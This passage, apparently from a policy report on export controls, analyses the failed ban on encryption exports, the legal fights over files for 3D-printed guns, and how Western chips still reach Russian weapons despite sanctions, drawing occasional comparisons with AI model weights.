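The investigation made PGP better known and led Zimmermann to test the rules with a book. The State Department had already allowed the export of a textbook that contained encryption code, so he had all of PGP's source code printed in a typeface that a scanner could read. In his *Author's preface to the book* (1995), he argues that the government would find it politically difficult to ban a book that anyone could find in a library. In January 1995 the publisher, MIT Press, asked the State Department to confirm that the book was exportable. When the department did not answer, MIT Press wrote again,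 gave it ten days to reply and published in March.

Activists put the idea into practice on a large scale in 1997. Ståle Schumacher, a Norwegian who ran an international PGP website, and some colleagues bought the source code of PGP 5 in twelve printed volumes, about 6,000 pages. They took the books to Norway, scanned them, corrected the errors and posted the result at the University of Oslo. Someone had already put a copy of the program on a Dutch server, presumably by exporting it illegally, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*, but the Norwegians wanted Europeans to have a lawful copy.

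Exporting PGP as printed source code was a lawful workaround, though not a completely safe one. The rules exempted printed code, but the government had reserved the right to restrict print that was easy to scan. It never used that power against PGP. IEEE Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported*, a newsletter report from the time, expressed uncertainty about whether American courts had approved exports of this kind.

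### Three lawsuits over source code

Philip Karn, a network engineer, challenged the distinction between paper and disk. In 1994 the State Department told him that he could export the textbook *Applied Cryptography*, by Bruce Schneier. He then asked about a floppy disk that held the same code as the book, and the department classified the disk as a "defense article". Karn mocked the decision, since people abroad could type in the code from the book.

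Karn lost in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (*Karn v. US Dept. of State*, 1996). Judge Charles Richey held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the government put on the Munitions List. He also rejected the free-speech claim because he found the rule neutral toward the ideas in the code. After the government moved control of most encryption exports to the Commerce Department in 1996, Karn reapplied, was refused and went back to court. In February 1999 a new judge granted him an evidentiary hearing, according to *The Applied Cryptography Case* (1999), Karn's own history of the suit. The rules changed before the case was decided, and Karn let the court dismiss it as moot. He wrote in a later version of *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000) that for practical purposes he had got everything he wanted.

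Daniel Bernstein came closest to winning a constitutional challenge to the export rules. The rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which turn any input into a short, fixed-length output. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein wrote Snuffle, a program that turned an ordinary hash function into an encryption system, partly to show that the rules were absurd. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the program, his English instructions and his academic paper, though it later dropped that requirement for the paper. Bernstein sued in 1995.

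The central question in the dispute was whether source code is speech or a device. The government argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can make a computer act without telling its user anything, and that the rules dealt only with what the code did. Bernstein replied that cryptographers use code to explain their ideas to one another, as mathematicians use equations. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three judges agreed with him. They held that people write source code to be read, and that a computer cannot run it until another program has translated it. The dissenting judge thought that exchanging code was more conduct than expression.

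The majority then found that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publishing, which American courts treat with deep suspicion. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they judged an export contrary to national security or foreign policy. No deadline applied once they had referred a case to the president, and applicants could not appeal to a court. The ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests, because it did not cover object code, the translated form that a computer runs, and it left room for a licensing scheme with clear criteria, firm deadlines and judicial review.

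The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. The case went back to the lower court, which ruled in 2003 that Bernstein lacked standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but would need a licence for the electronic version if it included the controlled code. The trial judge held that such code was not expressive enough for the First Amendment to protect. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit unanimously disagreed, but added that national security could outweigh the right to publish. To win on that ground, the government would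 have to prove that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it directly and materially. That is hard to prove about code that foreign websites already carry. The appeal judges never applied this test, because they sent the case back for the trial court to reconsider under the new rules.

Junger later complained that the government habitually got challenges to such rules dismissed by saying it did not intend to enforce them as written, according to LinuxSecurity's *Impact of Bernstein Cryptography Case Dismissal on Software Rights*. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether the government may require a license to publish source code, and the same question came up again with files for 3D-printed guns.

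### Foreign products and the rules of January 2000

American software companies argued that the ban was handing the market to foreign competitors. In June 1999, a George Washington University survey, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of them used algorithms stronger than DES. Industry sponsored the survey, which counted products rather than users. A long list of small suppliers does not prove that foreign customers were abandoning Microsoft, but it does prove that foreign governments and companies could buy strong encryption without asking Washington. According to a later George Washington University note on the project, *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*, the survey arguably helped to change the rules.

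Other pressures to relax the controls were at least as strong. In 1996 a National Research Council panel of sixteen experts, thirteen of them with security clearances, concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. A bill to relax the controls passed five House committees in 1999. The Clinton administration had hoped its allies would maintain controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser successor to CoCom. In 1998 its members agreed to exempt mass-market encryption only up to 64 bits. But each member decided for itself how to apply the agreed controls, and many Europeans had just learned of Echelon, an American-led interception network that they suspected of commercial spying. The Pentagon also wanted to buy ordinary commercial software, and manufacturers would not build strong encryption into it if that meant they could not export it.

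In September 1999 Vice President Al Gore announced that the government would relax the controls. Under the new rules, which took effect on 14 January 2000, key length mostly stopped determining whether a product could be exported. Companies could sell retail products abroad after a single review, which was supposed to take no more than thirty days, and programmers could post open source code if they notified the bureau that is now BIS. According to the Commerce Department's *2001 Foreign Policy Report*, the government could still review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern. In June 2000 the European Union ended controls on encryption exports among its members and close partners, and the United States matched the change in July.

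### Did the ban fail, or did it buy time?

By the end, the ban had failed to keep strong encryption from anyone who wanted it. PGP was available worldwide from 1991, and hundreds of foreign products followed.

Diffie and Landau opposed the controls, yet they judge that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years, because they measure it by its effect on the NSA's large-scale interception. For that purpose, it mattered less whether a dissident or a spy could encrypt than whether everyone's telephone calls and emails were encrypted automatically. Only the big software and equipment makers could make encryption automatic for everyone, and they had to export to survive. In 2000 the share of the world's communications that used encryption was still tiny.

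How much of this was due to the ban is uncertain. Diffie and Landau also blame the technical difficulty of adding encryption to existing systems and the little benefit of doing so before others had. The slow adoption after the ban supports their view. The legal obstacle had largely gone by 2000, but encrypted pages did not make up more than half of pages loaded in Firefox until around the beginning of 2017. Export rules cannot directly explain most of those seventeen years. They may explain some of them indirectly, because engineers designed much of the early internet while the ban was in force, and security is hard to add to a finished system. It seems reasonable to estimate that the ban delayed default encryption by several years, but nobody has measured the delay well.

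The export rules were still weakening security in 2015. Web servers and browsers from the 1990s had supported special "export-grade" settings, with 512-bit public keys, so that they could communicate with the weakened versions. (Public keys have to be much longer than ordinary ones for the same strength.) Many programs still included these settings fifteen years after the law had stopped requiring them. In March 2015 researchers at INRIA, Microsoft and other institutions announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection could trick a vulnerable browser into accepting an export-grade key, then break the key with about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of web servers with valid security certificates, including the one for the NSA's public website, still offered such keys.

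Logjam, announced that May, used a similar trick on a different method of agreeing keys. It exploited a weakness in the protocol itself, whereas FREAK had depended on bugs in browsers. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. Most of them used the same 512-bit number, so an attacker could do a week of calculation once and then break each connection in about a minute.

Researchers found both flaws, and there is no public record of criminals using them on a large scale. Software makers share the blame, since they could have deleted the old settings at any time after 2000. But the settings existed only because of the export rules, and the people they exposed in 2015 included the Americans the rules were meant to protect.

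### Encryption on the five features

Encryption software was extremely hard to control. Anyone abroad with one copy could make more for free, and the software kept working without support from its maker. Hundreds of foreign sellers also offered encryption. Customs officers had nothing to inspect, and the volunteers who arranged unlicensed exports were often the people best placed to notice them.

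Large manufacturers, however, obeyed the ban because they had offices in the United States, needed to sell millions of copies and supported their products for years. The ban therefore kept restricting them, and through them their ordinary customers, long after it had stopped restricting programmers.

A competent programmer in Oslo or Moscow could also write a strong encryption program from published descriptions, without needing an American program or any of the 805 listed products. DES had been public since 1977, and the ideas behind public-key cryptography were in academic journals by the end of that decade. By contrast, nobody can work out the weights of an unreleased AI model from a published paper.

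## Files for 3D-printed guns

In May 2013 the State Department applied the Munitions List, which it had once used to restrict encryption code, to the design files for a plastic pistol. A 3D printer builds an object in thin layers from a digital design, so anyone with the file and a suitable printer can make the object at home. American governments first tried to control the files, then the partly finished guns that companies sell, and are now trying to control the printers.

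### The 2013 takedown order

Cody Wilson, a Texas law student, founded Defense Distributed to publish gun designs. In May 2013 it posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of plastic. Within days the State Department told the group to remove the files while officials decided whether export controls covered them. The department regarded posting them as an export because foreigners could download them, and Defense Distributed had no export licence.

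The group complied. By then people had downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and some had put copies on file-sharing sites that had no reason to obey the State Department. The order did almost nothing to make the Liberator files harder to find, but it did restrain the one publisher that could be identified and wanted to operate legally, much as the encryption rules restrained large software companies after PGP had spread.

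Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued in 2015. The following year the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi refused, by two votes to one, to suspend the restriction while the case continued. The majority reasoned that Defense Distributed could publish later if it won, but that nobody could recall files published in the meantime if the government won. That argument was weaker for the Liberator, which had already spread widely, than for designs the company had not yet released.

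### The settlement and the move to the Commerce Department

In 2018 the Trump administration settled with Defense Distributed, agreeing to let it publish the files from 1 August and to pay nearly $40,000 of its legal costs. Several states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the release the day before it was due. He ruled the deal illegal in 2019, as TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) recounts, largely because the State Department had not explained why it no longer thought the files dangerous.

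The judge's order stopped Defense Distributed from posting the files online but allowed it to send them to customers inside the United States. From August to November 2018 the company ran its website as a shop and mailed the files on USB drives and memory cards, according to Judge Krause (2026) in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. This workaround was lawful, but that November New Jersey made it a crime to send such files to anyone in the state without a gun manufacturer's licence.

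In January 2020 the federal government moved most civilian firearms from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List. The Commerce Department added a rule that requires a licence to post a ready-to-print file openly on the internet if the file is for a complete gun, or for a frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism. In March 2020 a different federal judge in Seattle blocked the files' move to the Commerce list. The Ninth Circuit lifted that block in 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing the decision. Philip Karn's first suit over his floppy disk had failed for the same reason.

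Defense Distributed resumed publication in 2020 and now refuses access to people outside the United States and to people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. Anonymous designers have produced more capable guns since the Liberator, and they do no such screening.

### New Jersey's law and the First Amendment

Defense Distributed and the foundation also challenged the New Jersey law, arguing that all computer code is speech and relying on the encryption cases of the 1990s. The state toughened the law in 2022 by raising the offence from third to second degree, according to The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*.

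In February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, unanimously rejected that argument. Krause wrote that code can be speech, but that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. She borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who pointed out that robbing a bank is a good way to teach someone how to do it, but nobody has a right to rob a bank. Courts must therefore ask what kind of code it is, who is sending it to whom, how the recipient will use it and what ideas it conveys.

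The company lost because its complaint lacked the facts the court needed to answer those questions. The complaint listed file formats and mentioned files "concerning" the Liberator, which could have meant a printable design or a history of the gun. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add detail, and it declined. So the appeals court never decided whether a printable gun file is speech. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), by lawyers who favour gun control, overstates the ruling, since a fuller complaint might still succeed.

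Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. New Jersey waived its right to respond, but filed a response on 25 November after the justices asked for one, according to the docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). The Court has not yet said whether it will hear the case.

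### How many of these guns police recover

In the United States, a "ghost gun" is any home-made gun without a serial number, which police can seldom trace to a buyer. Most early ghost guns were built from kits of factory-made parts, so counts of ghost guns don't show how many were 3D-printed. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) calls them privately made firearms, and its total for that category also includes conversion devices, small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire continuously. US law treats each of these parts as a machine gun by itself.

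| Year | Suspected privately made firearms that police recovered and traced | Of which conversion devices |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 |

These figures come from ATF's *Privately Made Firearms*, which counts 92,702 home-made guns submitted for tracing from 2017 to 2023. The bureau attributes the rise partly to more home-made guns and partly to police who had learned to recognise and report them. It also thinks police hold many more that they never submitted.

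The total barely changed between 2022 and 2023, but the number of conversion devices almost doubled. Excluding them, the count fell about 11%, from 24,308 to 21,674. A federal rule on kits took effect in August 2022 and may have contributed to the fall, but a one-year drop in a count that depends on police reporting is weak evidence of that.

Nobody can divide these totals into printed guns and kit guns, because ATF did not update its tracing system to record 3D printing until August 2024. Everytown for Gun Safety, the gun-control group that includes Everytown Law, gathered figures from about twenty city police departments and counted just over 30 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024. Some of that increase must reflect officers looking for printed guns for the first time.

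Even the broad category of privately made guns, which includes printed ones, is a small part of American gun crime. Weingarten (2025), in *ATF Data Reveals PMFs Account for a Fraction of Firearm Traces*, an article on a gun-rights group's website, calculates from ATF data that privately made guns were 3.2% of the guns traced from 2017 to 2023, and 5.4% in 2023 alone. Police do not trace a random sample of crime guns, but the bias would have to be very large for printed guns to be a major source.

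### Where guns are easy to buy, and where they are not

In most of the United States, an adult with a clean record can buy a better gun in a shop than a printer can make. Printing mainly helps people who would fail a background check or do not want a record of the purchase. Police say that whoever killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, in Manhattan in December 2024 probably used a 3D-printed gun (Lieb 2026, *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*, Associated Press). According to the criminal complaint, the pistol officers found on the suspect had a metal slide and barrel. The suspect pleaded not guilty.

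All-plastic guns that can pass through a metal detector caused most of the alarm in 2013, but they have been much rarer. ATF's first documented seizure of a working one was in November 2021, more than eight years after the Liberator. Officers searching a convicted felon's basement in Wisconsin found 3D printers, printed frames, conversion devices and a .22 calibre plastic pistol that an airport-grade metal detector failed to detect. Investigators suspected the man of trading guns for methamphetamine, and he pleaded guilty to two firearms charges and received 46 months in prison.

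Printing may have changed American crime most through conversion devices. Ordinary customers cannot legally buy new ones, so printed copies supply something that shops do not. But smugglers also import metal ones, and the ATF's count does not separate these from printed ones.

European police have found printed guns mostly in the hands of extremists and hobbyists. In 2019 a London court jailed a student, Tendai Muswere, for three years in Britain's first conviction for printing a gun. In 2022 a court in Sheffield jailed four members of a far-right online group, three of whom had possessed parts of a partly printed gun. In 2023 a Finnish court convicted several far-right extremists of terrorism offences in a case that involved printed semi-automatic guns. In these countries an unlicensed gun is illegal however its owner got it, so prosecutors could bring charges over the gun itself, sometimes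 before it was finished, without needing controls on the file.

The exception to this record of early arrests is the 2019 attack in Halle, Germany, where a man tried to enter a synagogue and then killed two people. He carried several homemade guns, some with printed parts, which jammed repeatedly. Criminal gangs in Europe still rely mainly on smuggled guns and converted blank-firing pistols, which are more reliable.

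Printed guns played a larger part in Myanmar. After the army seized power in February 2021, some resistance groups printed semi-automatic carbines from a design by a German activist who opposed gun laws. Fighters used them in ambushes and to capture better weapons from soldiers. The printed guns appear to have become less important once the groups had captured, bought or made enough conventional arms. There is no reliable count of how many they printed.

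The files have therefore probably made little difference to gun crime in the United States, where printing mostly replaces other ways of getting a gun without a background check. In Europe, printing has given a few people a way to get a gun they might not otherwise have had. These low numbers are less reassuring for terrorism than for ordinary crime, because a terrorist needs only one gun.

### The Supreme Court on kits

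Because officials could not recall the files, they had more to gain from regulating the parts that companies sell, which have a seller, a price and a delivery address. Many kit makers argued that an unfinished gun was not a firearm, so they sold kits without licences, background checks or serial numbers. In 2022 an ATF rule extended those requirements to kits and unfinished frames that a buyer can readily complete.

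In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two, rejecting the claim that the Gun Control Act of 1968 could never cover such products. Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion discusses a kit called "Buy Build Shoot", which an ATF tester who had never seen such a kit made into a working pistol in 21 minutes. Gorsuch reasoned that words such as "weapon" often describe unfinished things when their purpose is clear, and that the Act already treats starter guns as firearms because people can readily convert them into working guns. The court did not decide whether the rule covers particular kits that take much more work to finish.

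The challengers had argued only about what the Act allows, which left room for constitutional claims. In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas, Reed O'Connor, accepted two of them. He found the ATF's eight-factor test for "readily" too vague for people to know when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a gun, according to TechSpot. He also held that the restrictions conflict with an American tradition of making guns at home. His order protects only Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation's present and future members, and it covers only four of the company's products (Josh C, *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era 'Ghost Gun' Rule Unconstitutional*). Later that month the Justice Department was still considering an appeal (Washington Examiner, *DOJ silence in major gun cases tests Second Amendment advocates' trust*, 2026).

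Rules on kits do little to control guns that people print themselves. Federal law still lets people print a detectable gun for their own use, generally without a serial number. Stricter control of kits may even encourage printing, since a file and a printer can replace the kit. Lieb reports that eleven states generally prohibit 3D-printed guns and six more require serial numbers on them. But police usually discover a breach only after finding the gun.

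### Printers that refuse gun parts

New York and California have passed laws meant to stop 3D printers from making guns. New York's law, signed in May 2026, requires a panel of experts to set standards for software that would compare each design with a library of gun parts and reject close matches. The requirement to install this software cannot take effect before 2029, and will take effect later if the panel finds the technology unready. The main requirement of California's law, enacted in October, will not take effect until ASTM, a private body that writes technical standards, issues a standard. The law exempts printers already in use (Udinmwen (2026), in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*).

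Supporters argue that software already recognises shapes well in other fields. A manager at Physna, a company that sells such software, told Lieb that the method is mature and ready for this use. A filter could plausibly catch an unaltered copy of a well-known file, which would stop some impulsive or inexpert users.

The printing industry doubts that the laws would stop anyone determined. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, supports both laws but said "it's not going to work", because criminals will alter their designs or use another machine. In *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, the trade journalist Stevenson (2026) points out that many gun parts have the same geometry as harmless parts, and that a model of a hand drill looks rather like a pistol. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation gave Lieb the example of an S-shaped wall hook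 that resembles a conversion device. Mir also objects that sending every design to an online service for checking would expose private and commercial work. The National Rifle Association complains that the laws burden only people who obey them.

A filter could easily block more ordinary objects than gun parts. If the world's three million or so printers each made one object a week, and one object in 100,000 were a gun part, they would make 30 gun parts a week. A filter that caught 90% of those and wrongly blocked 1% of everything else would stop 27 gun parts and about 30,000 ordinary objects. For the two numbers to be equal, its error rate on ordinary objects would have to fall to about one in 110,000. These figures are illustrative, but gun parts are certainly rare among printed objects.

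Gun parts are harder to detect than banknotes, which some photocopiers refuse to copy. Banknotes carry a fixed pattern that the copier can look for, and a forger who removes the pattern spoils the forgery. A gun part has no such mark, and it may still work after small changes to its shape. Both laws leave the difficult question of how similar is too similar to panels, which have not yet answered it.

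### Files, kits and printers on the five features

| Feature | Gun file | Parts kit | Printer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to copy? | Yes | No | No |
| Sellers | Anyone with a copy | Specialist companies | Many makers worldwide |
| Units needed | One | One per gun | One |
| Support after sale | None | Little | Little |
| Who could notice | Websites and other users | Seller, payment company, carrier | Maker, if detection works |

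The kit is the easiest of these to control, because its seller handles every sale and can lose the business by breaking the law. A gun file, like openly released model weights, stays in circulation no matter how many copies the authorities remove. Printers are physical objects, but they are harder to control than kits because some cost only a few hundred dollars, people buy them for thousands of lawful purposes, and one machine can make many guns.

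In one respect, gun files are easier for the authorities to deal with than encryption software. The software runs entirely on the user's computer, but a printed gun usually has to leave the house to harm anyone, and police can seize it. It also needs ammunition, which European shops sell only to people with a licence.

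## Western chips in Russian weapons

Russia has kept building missiles and drones with Western electronics throughout its full-scale war on Ukraine. After the invasion of February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, Taiwan and several other governments (the "coalition") banned the sale of such parts to Russia. Customs officers can seize microchips, unlike digital gun files. But the ban is still hard to enforce because chips, like 3D printers, have thousands of lawful uses, and the buyer is a large state with plenty of money.

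### What investigators found in the weapons

The best evidence comes from weapons that Russian forces lost or fired. *Silicon Lifeline*, a RUSI report (Byrne, Somerville and Byrne, 2022), identified at least 450 kinds of foreign electronic component in 27 weapons and other military systems. US companies appear to have made 317 of them (Euromaidan Press, *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine*, 2022). The American chipmakers Analog Devices and Texas Instruments made nearly a quarter of the Western parts (HeraldLIVE, *Russian weapons in Ukraine are powered by hundreds of Western parts*, 2022).

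Ukraine's government publishes a database of the foreign parts its experts find in Russian weapons. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Kyiv School of Economics' KSE Institute, reports that when the database held about 2,800 parts, 72% came from US companies and 4% from Chinese ones. In June 2024, the International Working Group on Russian Sanctions' *Export Controls* (2024) counted 3,175 parts in 100 weapons, or about 32 per weapon. By August 2026 the count had reached 5,816 parts in 202 weapons, or about 29 per weapon, according to TechRadar's *Russia is racing to build eleven thousand strike drones this month*. The count grew mostly because experts examined more weapons.

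Some of these parts could have come from stocks that Russia built up before the war, but date codes printed on the chips suggest that others are newer. In August 2026 Ukrainian forces shot down a Geran-4, a jet-powered attack drone, that contained nearly 100 foreign parts. Yurchenko (2026), in *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine*, reports that of the twelve parts with readable dates, seven were made in 2026, three in 2025 and two in 2024. A power diode with the markings of the US firm Vishay dated from mid-February, about six months before the drone was shot down. Vishay told reporters that it had blocked all shipments to Russia in February 2022. Investigators attribute parts by their markings, which a counterfeiter could copy, but fakes are unlikely to explain thousands of finds.

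Like the Geran-4, Russia's new mini cruise missile contains many foreign parts. *Russia's new mini cruise missile is packed with American technology* (Mukhina, 2026) reports 93, of which 52 are American. But teardowns cover only the weapons that Russia managed to build, so they cannot show how many more it was unable to build.

### Why the parts are hard to police

Many of the components are also used in household goods such as microwaves, and export controls did not cover these components in 2022, according to RUSI's *Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western parts, report says* (2022). Russia buys even the goods that governments later listed as most important in small deals. Ribakova told the US Senate in *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia’s War in Ukraine* (2024) that Russia imported $8.8 billion of these goods in the first ten months of 2023 through more than 800,000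 transactions. The average transaction was about $11,000, and there were more than 400 transactions for every end-use check that BIS made worldwide in fiscal 2025.

A chipmaker usually sells to distributors, who sell to other traders, and soon loses track of the goods. Many parts never enter a country that enforces the ban. About 27% of the listed goods that Russia bought in those ten months were made for coalition companies in factories outside the coalition, and roughly two-thirds of those goods came from China. A microcontroller in the Geran-4 bore the name of the European firm STMicroelectronics and had been assembled and tested in Malaysia.

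Russia's orders are also tiny compared with the lawful trade. Coalition countries sell so many of these goods to Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that analysts cannot identify the share that goes on to Russia.

Penalties for sellers have been light. Britain had opened more than 250 investigations into sanctions violations of all kinds by April 2024 but had issued only six fines for breaches of its trade sanctions on Russia, according to *EU Technology Trade Sanctions on Russia*, a paper by the campaign group B4Ukraine. Five of those fines averaged £73,000. The paper blames both a lack of investigators and the law, because EU rules often make an exporter liable only if officials can prove what the exporter knew.

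### The routes into Russia

Bilousova and colleagues used Russian customs records to trace the listed goods through each stage of the trade from January to October 2023. The table shows the share of imports by value.

| Stage | Coalition countries | Mainland China | Hong Kong | Turkey and UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters of the producer | 43.9% | 41.0% | not separated | not separated |
| Place of manufacture | 20.9% | 63.1% | not separated | not separated |
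| Location of the final seller | 9.7% | 38.0% | 30.9% | 10.2% |
| Last place of shipment | 4.8% | 53.2% | 22.7% | 10.3% |

Coalition companies were responsible for almost half of the goods, but coalition customs officers could have inspected less than a twentieth of them on their way to Russia. The rest of the trade was scattered among many sellers, and the biggest, a Hong Kong company, had under 2% of it. Russian arms factories rarely appeared in the records as buyers because other firms imported the goods. Some sales were legal because the bans have exemptions.

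The records include both substitution, such as a Chinese company selling Russia its own routers, and diversion, such as a Hong Kong trader selling it American processors. Chinese producers had 41% of the imports but only 4% of the parts in the Ukrainian database, probably because the list includes many civilian goods and weapons designers still preferred Western chips. Newer figures fit this explanation. In the KSE Institute's quarterly *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) found that China had taken over most categories of listed goods. But Hong Kong replaced the coalition's sales of processors and some other integrated circuits, which suggests that Western products were still reaching Russia.

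The supply routes to Russia also change. Malaysia's sales of listed bearings, optical parts and similar components to Russia peaked at $20 million in August 2024 and were below $1 million a month for most of 2025. IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions busting* describes how sales of some listed goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan grew in 2025. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan are in a customs union with Russia, so goods cross the border without customs inspection.

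### The Eurasian roundabout

The Central Asian route has had the closest statistical study. *The Eurasian Roundabout*, by Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, three economists connected with the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), examined exports from the EU and Britain to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. These exports jumped after February 2022, but that alone is weak evidence that the goods went on to Russia, because the three economies might have been growing or buying from Europe what they used to buy from Russia.

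The economists therefore made three comparisons at once: sanctioned goods against other goods, the three neighbours against the rest of the world, and the months after the sanctions against the months before. Let a and b be the growth in exports of sanctioned and other goods to the neighbours, and c and d the same for the rest of the world. The estimate is, in essence,

(a − b) − (c − d).

If exports of sanctioned goods to Russia's neighbours grew by 60% and exports of other goods by 25%, while the figures elsewhere were 8% and 3%, the result would be 35 minus 5, or 30 percentage points. A general boom in Kazakhstan raises exports of both kinds of goods to it, so it cancels out. So does a worldwide boom in the sanctioned products, which raises exports of them to the neighbours and elsewhere.

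*Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (2024), the fuller version of the study, finds that exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose about 25% to 45% more than exports of other goods. The gap opened in April 2022, weeks after the sanctions began, and there was no such trend before then.

The economists then compared exporters' and importers' records of the same trade. Germany's reported exports to Kyrgyzstan, for example, should roughly match Kyrgyzstan's reported imports from Germany. The figures for the three countries matched until 2021. In 2022 the ratio of reported imports to reported exports fell by more than 40 percentage points, and goods worth over $2 billion went missing in each of 2022 and 2023. The natural land route to these countries crosses Russia, and the missing goods apparently stayed there. Such "lost in transit" trade made up about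 half of the abnormal exports to the three countries.

Customs statistics cannot prove where any particular shipment ended up, but the timing of the extra exports and their concentration in sanctioned goods are hard to explain except as rerouting to Russia. The study found that all the extra exports to the three countries came to only about 10% of the direct trade Europe had lost with Russia, although the share was much higher for hundreds of individual products. Sales by China and Turkey filled more of the gap.

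### How far imports fell

Bilousova and colleagues found that Russia imported an average of $1.04 billion of the listed goods a month before the invasion. In March to July 2022 the monthly average was 45.5% lower, at $565 million. It returned to $1.04 billion in August to December, and in the first ten months of 2023 it was $932 million, 10% below the pre-war level. The pre-war level was unusually high because Russia had stocked up in late 2021.

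The KSE Institute's 2026 studies, by contrast, found that imports fell by more than half for an extended period. The earlier figures come from Russian customs records, but complete customs data became unavailable after 2023, so the newer studies use what Russia's trading partners report. The UAE reports nothing at this level of detail, and other countries have a motive to hide the trade. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) acknowledge in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, the first of these studies, that their method undercounts evasion. The customs records are more reliable for 2023, and the true fall since then is probably less than half in dollar terms.

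### What Russia paid

Dollar figures understate the effect of the controls if each part costs more, so markups are a useful measure of a control that leaks. *From sanctions to price surges*, a Bank of Finland study by Korhonen and Simola (2025), found large price increases even on goods from countries that had imposed no sanctions. Chinese prices for export-controlled goods sold to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar goods sold elsewhere, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that the value of China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose by 76% while the quantity fell by 13%, which means the unit price roughly doubled. Across 14 exporting countries, the average price of controlled goods rose by 75% while other prices did not change, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices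 on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*.

If Russia spent 10% less than before the war and paid 75% more for each item, it received about half as many items (0.9 / 1.75 = 0.51). This is rough, because the price rise runs to 2024 and the spending figure is for 2023.

Risinger and Hilgenstock measured the gap between what Russia pays and what others pay at the same time. In 2025 Russia paid China about 300% more than China's other customers did. Compared with world prices, however, Russia's premium on listed goods from all suppliers was below 50% for most of the war, and it seems to have fallen recently. Chinese goods are often cheap by world standards, which may explain part of the difference. Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021. They warn that the results depend heavily on how they treat outliers and combine different products. A customs code covers both cheap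 and expensive models, so some of the premium may come from Russia choosing better ones.

*Working Around Sanctions* (2025), from the French research centre CEPII, concludes that Russia's import prices rose mainly because exporters widened their margins, and that the cost of evasion does not explain the rise. A trader in a country without sanctions may run little risk of seizure, so the break-even condition for smuggling hardly limits the trade. The trader can charge more because the customer has few alternatives. The clearest example is computer-controlled machine tools, the kind of equipment that Toshiba Machine once sold to Leningrad. They are the only group of listed goods that Russia now imports in greater value than before the war, and it pays China a premium of close to 300% for them.

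### Poorer parts and lost time

*Out of Stock*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that shortages of high-end components had forced Russia to use lower-quality replacements. Simola's *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (2026) cites Russian surveys in which companies often rated substitutes, particularly Chinese ones, as worse. In early 2024, however, Ukrainian experts who dismantle weapons saw no clear sign that Russian or Chinese parts had replaced advanced Western ones. These findings may all be right, since Russia could have given missiles priority for the better chips and left other users with the rest.

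The evidence that the controls delayed Russian weapons production is weaker. Imports were far below normal for about five months in 2022, but Russia had prepared for that. Its purchases of integrated circuits from the Netherlands rose from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million that December. The Ukrainian government estimated that Russia made about 50 missiles a month in 2022 and 115 a month by the end of 2023. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many more missiles Russia would have built without the controls.

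### Which responses moved trade

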